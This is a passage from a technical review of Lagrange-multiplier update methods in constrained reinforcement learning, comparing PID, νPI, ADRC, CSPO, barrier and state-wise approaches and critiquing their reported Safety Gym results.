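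Too much friction is also a problem. With α = 1 and β = 4, the excess peaks at only 0.36 but shrinks slowly. Ten time units after the crossing, it is still 0.05, compared with 0.001 when β = 1. A training run that stopped early would end above the limit.

The exact form of the update matters too, so two papers that report the same gains may have tested different controllers. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien add the change K_I·Δ + K_P·(Δ − previous Δ) to the old λ and then clamp the result at zero. This would be the same controller as Stooke and colleagues' PI version if not for the clamp, which makes λ start rising as soon as cost rises, even when cost is far below the limit. With this update, α = β = 1 gives a peak of 0.45 and a total violation of 1.2 in the small problem.

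### Experiments in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues trained PPO on four Safety Gym tasks. Each batch had 13,312 steps from 104 parallel copies of the environment, so each cost estimate came from about 13 finished episodes. A run of 40 million steps had about 3,000 updates.

Integral control had oscillated on DoggoButton1, the Doggo button task. With K_I = 0.01, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits tested (50, 100, 150 and 200), and returns stayed good.

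Their most systematic test varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in DoggoGoal2, the level 2 goal task, with a cost limit of 50. They compared K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1, averaged four runs per setting, and scored each setting by its final return and its total constraint violation over training. With integral control alone (K_P = 0), raising K_I made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but also lowered return. With either proportional gain, most of the oscillation was indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. PI control achieved combinations of high return and low violation that integral control alone could not achieve at any K_I.

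The summed violation was also lower with PI control in PointGoal1 (limit 25), CarButton1 (limit 50) and DoggoButton1 (limit 200), again for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional gain made little difference. This is consistent with the small problem, where friction widens the range of usable α. Four runs per point is few for reinforcement learning, and the authors tested their own method with gains they chose by hand. An independent comparison, over 2,480 runs, did not appear until 2026.

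Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term separately. In DoggoButton1, it removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and PI control and slowed the approach to the limit. In two other tests, they raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. With derivative control, cost climbed toward the new limit more gradually and overshot it less, which is useful if people are monitoring a system and need time to intervene.

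### Why a very fast integral gain lowers return

Even if a large K_I removes the oscillation in cost, a proportional term is still needed because the oscillation moves into the multiplier. In the small problem with α = 100 and no proportional term, the excess peaks at only 0.19, but λ climbs to 3.71, nearly twice its correct value. As α grows, the swings in x shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√α, while the early swings in λ stay about as large as λ*.

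Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in DoggoButton1 at a limit of 200. They plotted u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the weight on cost, for integral control with K_I = 0.001, the same controller with a proportional term added (PI control), and integral control with K_I = 0.1. The faster integral controller removed the cost oscillation, but u swung between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and long-term return was lower. The policy learns almost nothing about reward when u is near 1 and almost nothing about safety when u is near 0. PI control kept u fairly steady despite the noise, so every update could improve reward.

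In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, Baelde (2026) points out that the disappearance of the cost swings seems to contradict the oscillator analysis, in which a higher gain makes the loop more prone to oscillate. He conjectures that the policy's own improvement disturbs the loop only at certain frequencies, and that a high enough K_I moves the loop's natural frequency out of that range. If so, oscillation should be worst at an intermediate K_I, but he hasn't tested this. A simpler explanation, which may be enough, is that swings that shrink like 1/√α eventually disappear in the noise of a 13-episode estimate.

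Baelde also shows the limits of a proportional term. He trained an agent whose constraint varied periodically, as spending limits in online advertising do over a day. The multiplier of an ordinary Lagrangian agent settled into oscillating at half the frequency of the variation. PID control suppressed most of this oscillation but not the multiplier's response to the variation itself, and it recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost return.

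### Making the gains independent of reward scale

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes λ* ten times as large. In the small problem, λ* would rise from 2 to 20, and the integral would need ten times as much violation to reach it. Keeping the same behavior therefore requires multiplying all three gains by 10. Reward sizes differ between tasks, and the balance between reward and cost also shifts during a single run, so gains that work for one task or stage of training may fail in another.

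Stooke and colleagues' solution is to rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. The policy then follows

(1 − u)∇J_R − u·s·∇J_C, where s = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖.

At u = ½, which corresponds to λ = 1, reward and cost contribute equally to the update. λ should also settle at 1, because ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C at the constrained optimum, so the ratio s equals the original λ* and the multiplier on the rescaled gradient must be 1. In effect, the method estimates the size of λ* from the gradients, and the controller makes corrections around that estimate.

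"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tested this rescaling in PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.001, K_P = 0.1, and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without rescaling, the three runs behaved very differently, and at a factor of 10, λ had not reached its full value by the end of training. With rescaling, the cost and return curves were nearly identical across the three runs. An alternative version, which compared how far reward and cost updates would each move the policy's action probabilities, gave less uniform results.

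The rescaling adjusts only for the units of reward. The controller's input, Δ, is still in units of cost, so multiplying the costs and the limit by 10 has the same effect as multiplying every gain by 10.

### Momentum and νPI

Momentum on the multiplier, as already noted, acts like a proportional term with the wrong sign. Sohrabi and colleagues work out the size of that term by treating momentum methods as special cases of their own PI controller, νPI. Their controller smooths the violation before the proportional term uses it:

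ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)Δ

λ = λ₀ + κ_p·ξ + κ_i·(sum of all Δ so far),

with a clamp at zero for inequality constraints. The smoothing coefficient ν lies between 0 and 1 in ordinary use, and ν = 0 gives a standard PI controller.

Standard (Polyak) momentum with step size a and momentum coefficient m corresponds to ν = m and

κ_i = a/(1 − m), κ_p = −am/(1 − m)².

At the common setting m = 0.9, κ_i is 10a and κ_p is −90a. The proportional gain acts as friction, so a negative value reduces it. With a = 0.01, κ_p would be −0.9, enough to cancel roughly nine tenths of the friction in the small problem. Nesterov momentum, a one-step look-ahead variant, has a κ_p of −81a, which is only slightly better.

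A negative m makes κ_p positive, which may explain why other researchers had found negative momentum helpful in similar problems. But for any m between −1 and 0, the formulas keep κ_p below half of κ_i. In some of their best runs on image classifiers, Sohrabi and colleagues used a κ_p of 9.6 and a κ_i of 0.0008, a ratio of 12,000 to one, which is far beyond what any momentum setting can produce.

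With a positive κ_p, νPI can lower λ while the constraint is still violated, provided the violation has shrunk enough since earlier updates. On the small classification problem where Adam failed, which was to separate two species of iris with 70 multipliers, gradient updates and momentum of either sign also failed to converge on the correct values. Only νPI converged on them, and only when κ_p was at least 1.

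Sohrabi and colleagues also varied κ_p while training image classifiers with a single limit on the density of the whole network. The table shows final density minus the limit, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Negative numbers mean that density ended below the limit on average.

| κ_p | Limit 50% | Limit 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient updates) | −17.0 | −13.9 |
| 4 | −3.3 | −8.7 |
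| 8 | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| 12 | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| 16 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 24 | +3.6 | +5.7 |

A low κ_p leaves the network much sparser than it has to be, and a high one leaves it over the density limit at the end of training, as would happen in the overdamped case of the small problem. At the 30% limit, raising κ_p from 0 to 12 increased training accuracy from 95.9% to 97.3%. Because density rises almost steadily with κ_p, one can search for a good value by repeatedly halving the search range. The same search is unreliable for Adam's step size, because the final density goes up and down as the step size increases.

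νPI wasn't the best method everywhere. With a limit of 10% on every layer, its test accuracy averaged 42.8%, with large variation between runs. A simple trick, resetting a multiplier to zero whenever its constraint is satisfied, gave 73.1%. The trick depends on exact measurements, however. In reinforcement learning, one lucky batch could reset the multiplier while the policy was still unsafe.

### Choosing gains with noisy costs

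The standard objection to PID multipliers, which *CSPO* (2026) repeats, is that they reduce oscillation but add settings to tune. Stooke and colleagues' version has six: three gains, separate smoothing coefficients for the proportional and derivative terms, and the number of updates over which to measure the change in cost. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien confirm that the proportional gain needs tuning in principle. Raising it damps oscillation but eventually makes the problem ill-conditioned (progress becomes very slow in some directions), and the best value depends on the unknown solution. In the density experiments, for example, the gains that gave results closest to the limit were around 10 for a limit of 50% and 14 for 30%, while 1.6 was enough for 10%.

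The smoothing settings are needed because cost estimates are noisy. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.001, an error of one unit in the cost estimate would move λ by 1 through an unsmoothed proportional term and by 0.001 through the integral. Sohrabi and colleagues found that νPI without smoothing made the multipliers unstable on their fairness task. With ν = 0.99, νPI reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient updates. But smoothing reintroduces some lag. Stooke and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.95 on the proportional term, which cuts independent noise to about 16% of its size but means the data are 19 updates old on average.

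The derivative term is the most sensitive to noise. Suppose cost rises by 0.5 per batch and each estimate has a standard error of 5. The difference between two consecutive estimates then has a standard error of about 7, which hides the real change. Stooke and colleagues compared costs 15 updates apart, over which the real change would be 7.5, and also smoothed the signal. Clipping biases the term upward because it keeps the upward errors and discards the downward ones. Even if the true cost were constant, the unsmoothed term in this example would average 2.8 instead of zero and constantly push λ up. The integral can compensate by settling lower, but once it reaches zero, any remaining bias makes the policy overconservative.

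In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested how sensitive PID control is to its gains. They ran 30 combinations of gains, with five random seeds each, on a simulated task with several constraints. Only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, kept costs fairly steady near their limits, and they conclude that the robustness found with one constraint may not carry over to several. Two details weaken this conclusion. Each of their curves averages all the runs that share one gain, which can hide a good combination among bad ones. Their printed formula also adds the whole PID output to the old λ instead of replacing λ with that output, so violations accumulate twice. In the small problem, swings under that rule grow whenever K_I exceeds K_P(1 + K_D), as it does at K_I = 1 and K_P = 0.25 for every K_D they tried. If their code follows the formula, part of the sensitivity comes from the extra accumulation and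 not from PID control as Stooke and colleagues defined it. Because PID is hard to tune, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a controller that estimates disturbances during training.

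## Multiplier updates that estimate disturbances or use the slope of the constraint

A PID controller with fixed gains doesn't account for changes during training in how much policy improvement raises or lowers cost, or in how sensitive cost is to the policy's parameters. Two methods from 2026 measure these effects during training. ADRC-Lagrangian estimates the effect of policy improvement on cost and cancels it, while Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) measures how steeply cost changes with the parameters.

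### The moving reference in ADRC-Lagrangian

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an industrial control technique that dates from 1998. Zhang and colleagues use it to set the Lagrange multiplier. Their controller doesn't aim directly at the limit d. It aims at a reference r, which starts at the current cost, moving at the current rate, and then follows

r″ = −2c·r′ − c²(r − d),

where c sets how quickly the budget tightens. This is the equation of a spring with just enough friction to settle without oscillating.

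Suppose the cost starts steady at 60, the limit is 25, c = 0.1 and one unit of time is one update. The reference is then about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 28 after 40. A policy with a cost of 45 at the tenth update is 20 over the limit but below the reference, so the proportional term does not push its cost down. The method therefore permits early violations by design. Zhang and colleagues argue that a large initial gap would otherwise cause abrupt jumps in λ, followed by overshoot.

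In the small problem, we can see when this helps by giving the PI controller, with α = β = 1, the gap to the reference instead of the gap to the limit.

| Target | Peak excess | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 0.74 | 2 |
| Reference with c = 1 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| Reference with c = 3 | 0.68 | 1.9 |

With c = 1, the reference itself rises to 1.45 before returning to 1, because it starts with the same upward speed as x, which is 3. With c = 3, the reference never passes the limit, and the controller starts to raise λ before x reaches the limit.

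### The observer and the PID law behind it

The other part of the method is an observer, a running estimate of whatever is moving cost apart from the multiplier. It rests on a simple model,

J_C″ = f − λ,

in which f, the disturbance, combines the policy's improvement, noise and everything else that the model leaves out. The controller knows λ and measures cost, so it can infer f. Its estimate f̂ follows the rule f̂′ = ω(f − f̂), where ω is the observer gain. A higher ω makes the estimate catch up faster.

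Write z for the gap J_C − r. The multiplier is

λ = k₁z + k₂z′ + f̂ − r″.

The first two terms close the gap, f̂ cancels the disturbance, and r″ allows for the acceleration of the reference. Substituting this λ into the observer's rule gives f̂′ = ω(z″ + k₂z′ + k₁z), which integrates to f̂ = ω(z′ + k₂z + k₁∫z). The whole law is therefore

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)z + ωk₁∫z + (k₂ + ω)z′ − r″.

This is PID control of the gap to the moving reference, with one extra term for the reference's acceleration. The observer ties the three gains together through K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω, but adds no new kind of signal. If k₁, k₂ and ω are all positive, K_P × K_D is greater than K_I, which is the condition for a PID loop to be stable in this model.

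The PID baseline in the experiments doesn't meet that condition. Its gains were 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, so K_P × K_D is 0.001, a tenth of K_I. The baseline compares costs ten updates apart, which could make its effective K_D ten times larger, but the product would then only equal K_I. Plain integral control also fails the condition, because its K_P and K_D are zero. Zhang and colleagues call both methods special cases of theirs, but these versions fit only if k₂ may be negative.

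However, the model may not describe PPO well. It assumes that λ sets the acceleration of cost, but in plain gradient descent on the Lagrangian, including in the small problem, λ sets the speed at which cost changes. Zhang and colleagues call the model a local abstraction, so their convergence guarantees apply to the model and not to the policy.

Noise is also a problem, because raising ω raises the noise-sensitive derivative gain, K_D, by the same amount. During training, the algorithm sets ω from the largest observed ratios of changes in the cost's acceleration to changes in the cost or its speed. Such a ratio can be very large when two successive costs are nearly equal, so noise may push ω far above the value that the real dynamics require.

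### Results for ADRC-Lagrangian

Zhang and colleagues trained the Car, Racecar and Ant robots for 4 million steps with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The violation rate here is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit. Each cell gives the results for gradient, PID and ADRC multipliers, in that order.

| Training | Violation rate (%) | Average excess | Average cost |
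|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68.45 / 62.36 / 42.23 | 21.5 / 12.4 / 11.7 | 43.4 / 33.7 / 29.2 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 80.87 / 72.30 / 47.08 | 31.2 / 27.1 / 12.3 | 54.2 / 49.0 / 30.1 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 48.24 / 40.05 / 34.75 | 8.5 / 6.7 / 6.3 | 27.6 / 23.9 / 22.4 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64.31 / 49.33 / 34.03 | 22.9 / 11.7 / 6.2 | 43.7 / 30.9 / 22.0 |

The CarPush figures for TRPO come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 54.86%, 44.79% and 29.11% for CarPush, but the appendix lists nearly identical numbers for a different task, CarGoal. The paper defines the average excess as a mean over violating episodes only, but that would make some of the reported average costs impossibly high, so it must be a mean over all episodes.

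ADRC has the lowest value in every cell, but violations remain common. With PPO, nearly half the episodes on RacecarGoal still exceeded the limit, and average cost stayed above 25 on both tasks. With DDPG or TD3, which learn from stored experience, more than 98% of episodes on the Car robot's button task exceeded the limit under each of the three multipliers.

The baseline results also vary widely between experiments. TRPO with a gradient multiplier violated the limit in 64.31% of RacecarGoal episodes in the main comparison, but in 87.33% in the parameter sensitivity tests. This difference of 23 percentage points is not much smaller than the 30-point difference between the gradient multiplier and ADRC in the main comparison.

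An ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal tests the two parts of the method separately. The full version had a violation rate of 33.08%. Replacing the moving reference with the fixed limit raised the rate to 65.40%, and fixing the gains at the PID baseline's values raised it to 54.08%. The appendix swaps the last two figures, so the moving reference may account for the smaller increase. The reference's effect also depends on the task and algorithm. On CarButton, removing it raised TRPO's violation rate from 26.35% to 74.95% but left PPO's almost unchanged, at 92.53% against 93.68%.

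None of these tests rules out the simpler explanation that ADRC just used better gains. With the default k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, an ω of 1 would make K_I ten times and K_D about a hundred times as large as in the PID baseline. On CarPush, raising PID's K_D from 0.01 to 1 cut its violation rate from 67.28% to 50.55%. ADRC's default settings did much better in the same set of tests, at 16.25%, but the paper doesn't compare ADRC with a PID controller tuned over all three gains.

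Zhang and colleagues also present ADRC as a way to avoid manual tuning, but their results on CarPush with PPO are evidence against this. At k₁ = 1, ADRC's violation rate was 86.08%, worse than both baselines. At c = 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, it was 16.25%, 56.70% and 12.30%. A smooth effect of c would not produce that pattern, so results probably vary a lot between single runs.

Safer training sometimes lowered return. On the running hopper task, TRPO with PID had a return of 1,448 during training at an average cost of 24.4, while ADRC had a return of 1,081 at a cost of 12.0, less than half the limit. ADRC's final policy had the higher return, 1,384 compared with 1,038 for PID, so its lower return during training did not persist on this task.

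### Scaling the correction by the slope of the constraint

CSPO keeps the ordinary gradient-updated multiplier and adds a correction that acts only above the limit. Write g for J_C − d, and ‖∇g‖ for the length of its gradient, which measures how fast cost changes as the policy's parameters move. If g were linear, the nearest parameters within the limit would be a distance of g/‖∇g‖ away. The correction aims to cover a fraction κ of that distance. *CSPO* achieves this by subtracting a penalty from the objective,

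(κ/2)·max(0, g)²/‖∇g‖²,

so that the policy behaves as if the multiplier were

λ + κ·max(0, g)/‖∇g‖².

This amounts to proportional control above the limit, with a gain that depends on the slope. Suppose cost is 10 over the limit and κ = 0.3. Where the slope is 2, the correction adds 0.75 to the multiplier, which would move the parameters a distance of 1.5. Where the slope is 20, it adds only 0.0075, which would move them 0.15. Either step would lower cost by 3. A fixed proportional gain would add the same amount to the multiplier in both places, so it would change cost a hundred times as much where the slope is 20.

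The scaling also makes the correction independent of the units of cost, which Stooke and colleagues' rescaling of the gradients did not achieve. Another advantage is that the correction weakens as the predicted cost falls during PPO's gradient steps on a batch, whereas a PID multiplier stays fixed during those steps. Because the penalty and its gradient are both zero within the limit, the constrained problem keeps the same solutions. In the small problem the slope is always 1, so with α = 1 and κ = 1 the peak excess is 0.74, as under PI control. At κ = 0.3, the value the paper used for navigation tasks, the peak excess is 0.96.

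The experiments compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit. On the Point robot's goal task, its return was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.4 at 25.1 for PID. On the half-cheetah running task, CSPO's return was 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, lower than PID's 2,798 at 24.2.

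The paper also measured how many epochs each method took to return within the limit after a violation. APPO, in the third column, is a 2023 method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian without adjusting for slope.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
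| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 9.3 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, but it didn't always have fewer violations. In the paper's PointButton results, CSPO had 104 violations and PPO-Lagrangian had 83.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the slope, because *CSPO* does not report a run with the slope fixed at 1. The paper cites CSPO's lead over APPO as evidence for the scaling, but APPO also differs in when its penalty starts and how it updates λ. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, and its return on PointGoal, 23.1, is within the margin of error of CSPO's.

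The slope is also difficult to estimate because sampling noise adds to the squared length of a gradient on average. The estimated slope therefore tends to be too high, which makes the correction too weak. This bias matters most where the true slope is small, which is also where the correction needs to be strongest. The implementation smooths and clips the estimate, which reduces its variance but doesn't remove the bias.

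### The price of acting before the limit

CSPO corrects the policy only after a violation, whereas a barrier method penalizes the policy as it approaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty of −(1/τ)·log(−g) from the objective, where τ is a constant. Once g passes −1/τ², very close to the limit, a straight line replaces the logarithm so that the penalty stays finite. The slope of the penalty acts as a multiplier, which equals 1/(τs) at a distance s inside the limit and is capped at τ.

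This removes the lag because the weight on cost depends only on the current cost, not on accumulated violations. In the small problem with τ = 10, x rises from 0 to 0.951 and stops there, short of 1, without overshoot or oscillation. The lost reward is 0.099, compared with 0.195 at τ = 5 and 0.050 at τ = 20. These values are just under 1/τ, the bound that Yang and colleagues derive for one constraint. They then add a bonus for exploring near the boundary, which loosens the bound.

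A larger τ loses less reward but makes the barrier steeper. At τ = 20, moving x 0.01 closer to the limit raises the weight on cost from 2.0 to 3.4, so small errors in the cost estimate would cause large changes in the policy's objective. A τ that is too small leaves x over the limit. At τ = 1, the weight can't reach λ* = 2, and x settles at 2, one unit over the limit, with no accumulated term to correct it.

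Acting early also doesn't guarantee safety in practice. In *CSPO*'s experiments, IPO, an older log-barrier method, finished over the limit on all four navigation tasks, with costs between 27.1 and 34.7. On the hopper task, Zhang and colleagues found that IPO violated the limit more often than reward constrained policy optimization, which uses a gradient-updated multiplier, but by less on average. IPO violated it in 52% of training episodes with an average excess of 1.7, compared with 38% and 5.5 for reward constrained policy optimization.

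Acting before the limit is reached need not reduce reward. APPO's penalty also starts inside the limit, once g exceeds −λ/ρ, where ρ is the penalty's strength. From there the weight on cost is λ + ρg, which is less than λ inside the limit and equal to λ at the limit. If λ has converged to λ*, the policy can therefore settle exactly at the limit.

### Guidance that never weakens

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses a different cause of oscillation. λ falls as soon as the policy is safe, and optimizing for reward then makes it unsafe again. The method works with SAC and TD3, which learn from stored experience and train a cost critic, a network that predicts an action's total future cost. If the critic predicts that the policy's action will exceed the cost limit, the algorithm tries 15 or 63 small random changes to the action. It picks the change that best combines low predicted violation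 with small size, and training then moves the policy toward the changed action.

The pull has its own multiplier, μ, which grows whenever the algorithm finds a safer action and otherwise stays the same. The pull stops when the critic predicts that the policy is safe. Because μ never falls, the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

Unlike a barrier, this guidance has no effect until the predicted limit is reached, yet the trained policies' costs ended up far below the limit. The table shows the return for SAC under a cost limit of 25, with average cost in brackets.

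| Task | Gradient multiplier | PID multiplier | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 20.6 (21.3) | 26.2 (26.5) | 25.6 (12.6) |
| CarGoal | 34.8 (25.9) | 34.8 (23.1) | 31.8 (13.0) |
| PointButton | 32.6 (26.9) | 33.2 (22.0) | 29.4 (14.4) |
| Walker2d | 921 (27.1) | 1,608 (17.1) | 2,831 (1.5) |

On CarGoal and PointButton, SGPC's cost was little more than half the permitted limit, and its return was about 10% lower than the gradient multiplier's. On the running Walker2d task, its return was three times the gradient multiplier's and its cost was almost zero, probably because the baselines' training was unstable there. Removing the pull toward safer actions reduced SGPC's return on that task to 861.

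The unused budget probably results from the guidance checking each sampled situation separately, whereas the original limit applies only to the average. A policy whose average cost is exactly 25 will usually have some situations with a predicted cost above 25, and SGPC pushes against those even if safer situations offset them. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original problem remains the best under their added constraint, provided it satisfies that constraint, but a policy that uses its whole budget usually won't.

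### One multiplier for every state

Some methods impose a separate limit in every state the system can be in, so each state needs its own multiplier. A robot's states are continuous, so no table could hold all the multipliers, and a neural network has to compute the multiplier λ(s) from the state s. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) explains why the usual gradient update makes such a network oscillate more than a single multiplier does.

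All states share the network's parameters, so raising λ in one state also changes it in similar ones. Suppose a robot is 10 over the limit in a state next to a hazard and 5 under it in a nearby safe state, and 80% of any change in one state's multiplier carries over to the other. With a learning rate of 0.01, separate multipliers would rise by 0.1 in the dangerous state and fall by 0.05 in the safe one. With the shared network, the dangerous state's multiplier rises by only 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, and the safe state's rises by 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03.

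The safe state's multiplier thus moves in the wrong direction, and the policy becomes too cautious there. Each multiplier lags behind the cost in its own state and also receives delayed corrections for neighboring states. The resulting policy changes alter the costs in both states, which starts another round of corrections.

Forgetting adds a slower cycle. Once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data contain few states near it. Updates on other states can then erase the high multiplier that kept the policy away, and the policy returns to the hazard.

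The proposed remedy adds a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately to violations while the multipliers are still adjusting, much as a proportional term does. It also trains the multiplier network to match computed targets instead of taking gradient steps on the violation. The target for each sampled state is max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) measures the predicted violation from that state onward. If changing one state's multiplier also changes another's, the second multiplier no longer matches its target, and the same training step works to correct the error.

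## A comparison of fixed, gradient and PID multipliers over 2,480 runs

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods they tested. Spoor and colleagues, who had no new method to promote, compared fixed multipliers with gradient and PID updates, always with PPO. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* first appeared in October 2025 and covered four tasks at one cost limit. The figures below come from the March 2026 revision, which is much larger and has a different emphasis.

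The revision uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, all at level 1. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant runs under a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers spaced by equal ratios from 0.1 to 10. They then estimated λ* for two constraint limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. For each limit, they trained policies in three ways: with λ fixed at the estimate, with gradient updates and with PID updates. With ten random seeds per setting, there were 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs, each lasting 35 million steps, or 1,750 batches.

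### The return-cost frontier

Each fixed multiplier produces one average cost and one average return at the end of training. A smoothed curve through the 25 points estimates the best return attainable at each cost. In the small problem, this frontier is −½(x − 3)², where x is the cost. Its slope is 3 − x, so tightening the limit from 1 to 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.205, while tightening it from 2.5 to 2.4 reduces the reward by only 0.055.

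How restrictive a limit is therefore depends on the slope of the curve at that point, so readers can't judge it from the number alone. On the button task the slope is roughly constant. On the hopper task the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that.

Slopes are comparable only within a task, because they depend on the units of return. Spoor and colleagues call the running tasks more restrictive than the navigation tasks, although they attribute the steeper slopes to differences in scale. The order can reverse when the loss is measured as a share of return. With fixed multipliers, cutting the cost from 25.5 to 8.5 on PointGoal1, a navigation task, reduced return by 76%, while cutting it from 410 to 3 on Walker2d, a running task, reduced return by 38%.

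The curves also show only what this version of PPO attained. Paternain and colleagues' argument about mixing policies implies that the true frontier can't become steeper as cost rises. The hopper's measured curve does, so either the trained policies fell short of the best possible return or the smoothing distorted the curve. A different learner can also shift the measured frontier. *SHAPO* (2026), which changes how the policy is optimized, obtained better combinations of return and cost than the unmodified algorithms at every initial multiplier it tested. In a preliminary test by Spoor and colleagues on the circling task, PPO had a better frontier than SAC.

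The multipliers are harder to interpret, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, as Stooke and colleagues had proposed. With exact gradients, varying a fixed multiplier would then trace no frontier. In the small problem, the rescaled update is proportional to (1 − λ)(3 − x), so x goes to 3 for any λ below 1 and decreases without limit for any λ above 1. But in the experiments λ* ranged from 0.07 to 7.95, probably because noise can dominate the estimated lengths of both gradients and make the scaling factor nearly constant. If so, these values of λ* depend on the batch size and can't be reused in another setup.

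### Rankings that change with the limit

The table gives the average return over the last 5% of training, with the average cost and its standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.80 (8.5 ± 4.8) | 6.62 (9.1 ± 2.5) | 22.34 (27.5 ± 2.1) |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.80 (25.5 ± 1.8) | 22.83 (25.5 ± 0.6) | 24.73 (30.8 ± 2.0) |
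| PointCircle1, 25 | 45.16 (4.8 ± 3.9) | 41.80 (19.9 ± 7.7) | 46.10 (23.4 ± 6.6) |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 (3.0 ± 3.8) | 3,128 (22.6 ± 5.6) | 3,132 (29.8 ± 12.7) |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 (410 ± 319) | 3,400 (382 ± 59) | 4,089 (418 ± 25) |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 (4.8 ± 3.0) | 2,746 (22.3 ± 15.1) | 2,965 (16.8 ± 28.3) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284 ± 428) | 2,940 (315 ± 191) | 3,366 (387 ± 62) |

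On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID had more than three times the return of the gradient update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. On PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier came within 1 of PID's return with a cost of less than a fifth of the limit, so allowing more cost would have added very little return there.

Spoor and colleagues count a method as best if it has the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. By that rule, the gradient update is best in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. All three methods exceeded the limit in the remaining combination, PointGoal1 at 25. The best method for a given task often changes with the limit, and they conclude that no method is consistently best. They recommend testing at several limits chosen from the slope of the frontier, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1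 or 5, 200 and 400 for the hopper. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, still uses a single limit, classifying a policy as safe if its cost is below 25.

The recommendation is sensible, but the ranking is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many runs. Allowing costs up to 5% over the limit would give the fixed multiplier two more wins, on PointGoal1 at a limit of 25 and Walker2d at 400. Some winning margins are also small compared with the spread between seeds. On the hopper at a limit of 400, PID beat the gradient update by 31 points of return, with standard deviations of 160 and 140. Noise alone would also split the wins between two equally good methods.

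An average within the limit can also include very unsafe runs. The fixed multiplier is the official winner on HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, with an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. If every run had stayed within the limit, the standard deviation could not have been much above 200, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. For example, seven runs near zero and three near 950 would produce about these figures.

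A fixed multiplier is prone to this because it doesn't adjust when cost ends up at the wrong level. Where the frontier is nearly straight, one value of λ can give almost the same value of L across a wide range of costs, as in the linear example where x = 1 and x = 3 gave the same L. Small differences between seeds can then determine the cost at which a run ends.

Rankings can also reverse between studies that use the same cost limit. On the hopper task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues recorded a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5 for the gradient update and a return of 1,444 at a cost of 26.6 for PID. They used the OmniSafe library, whose own benchmark, *On-Policy Algorithms*, reports the opposite order. In its runs of 10 million steps, PID had a return of 1,713 at a cost of 9.0, and the gradient update had a return of 962 at a cost of 14.0.

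### One very slow PID controller

Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at 0. These gains are so small that, without smoothing, a violation of 25 adds only 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term. OmniSafe's PID code doesn't scale this up. The comment above the update includes an extra learning rate, but the code doesn't use one. The code also smooths the proportional term, so with the study's smoothing coefficient of 0.95, a sudden violation of 25 adds only 0.000125 at first.

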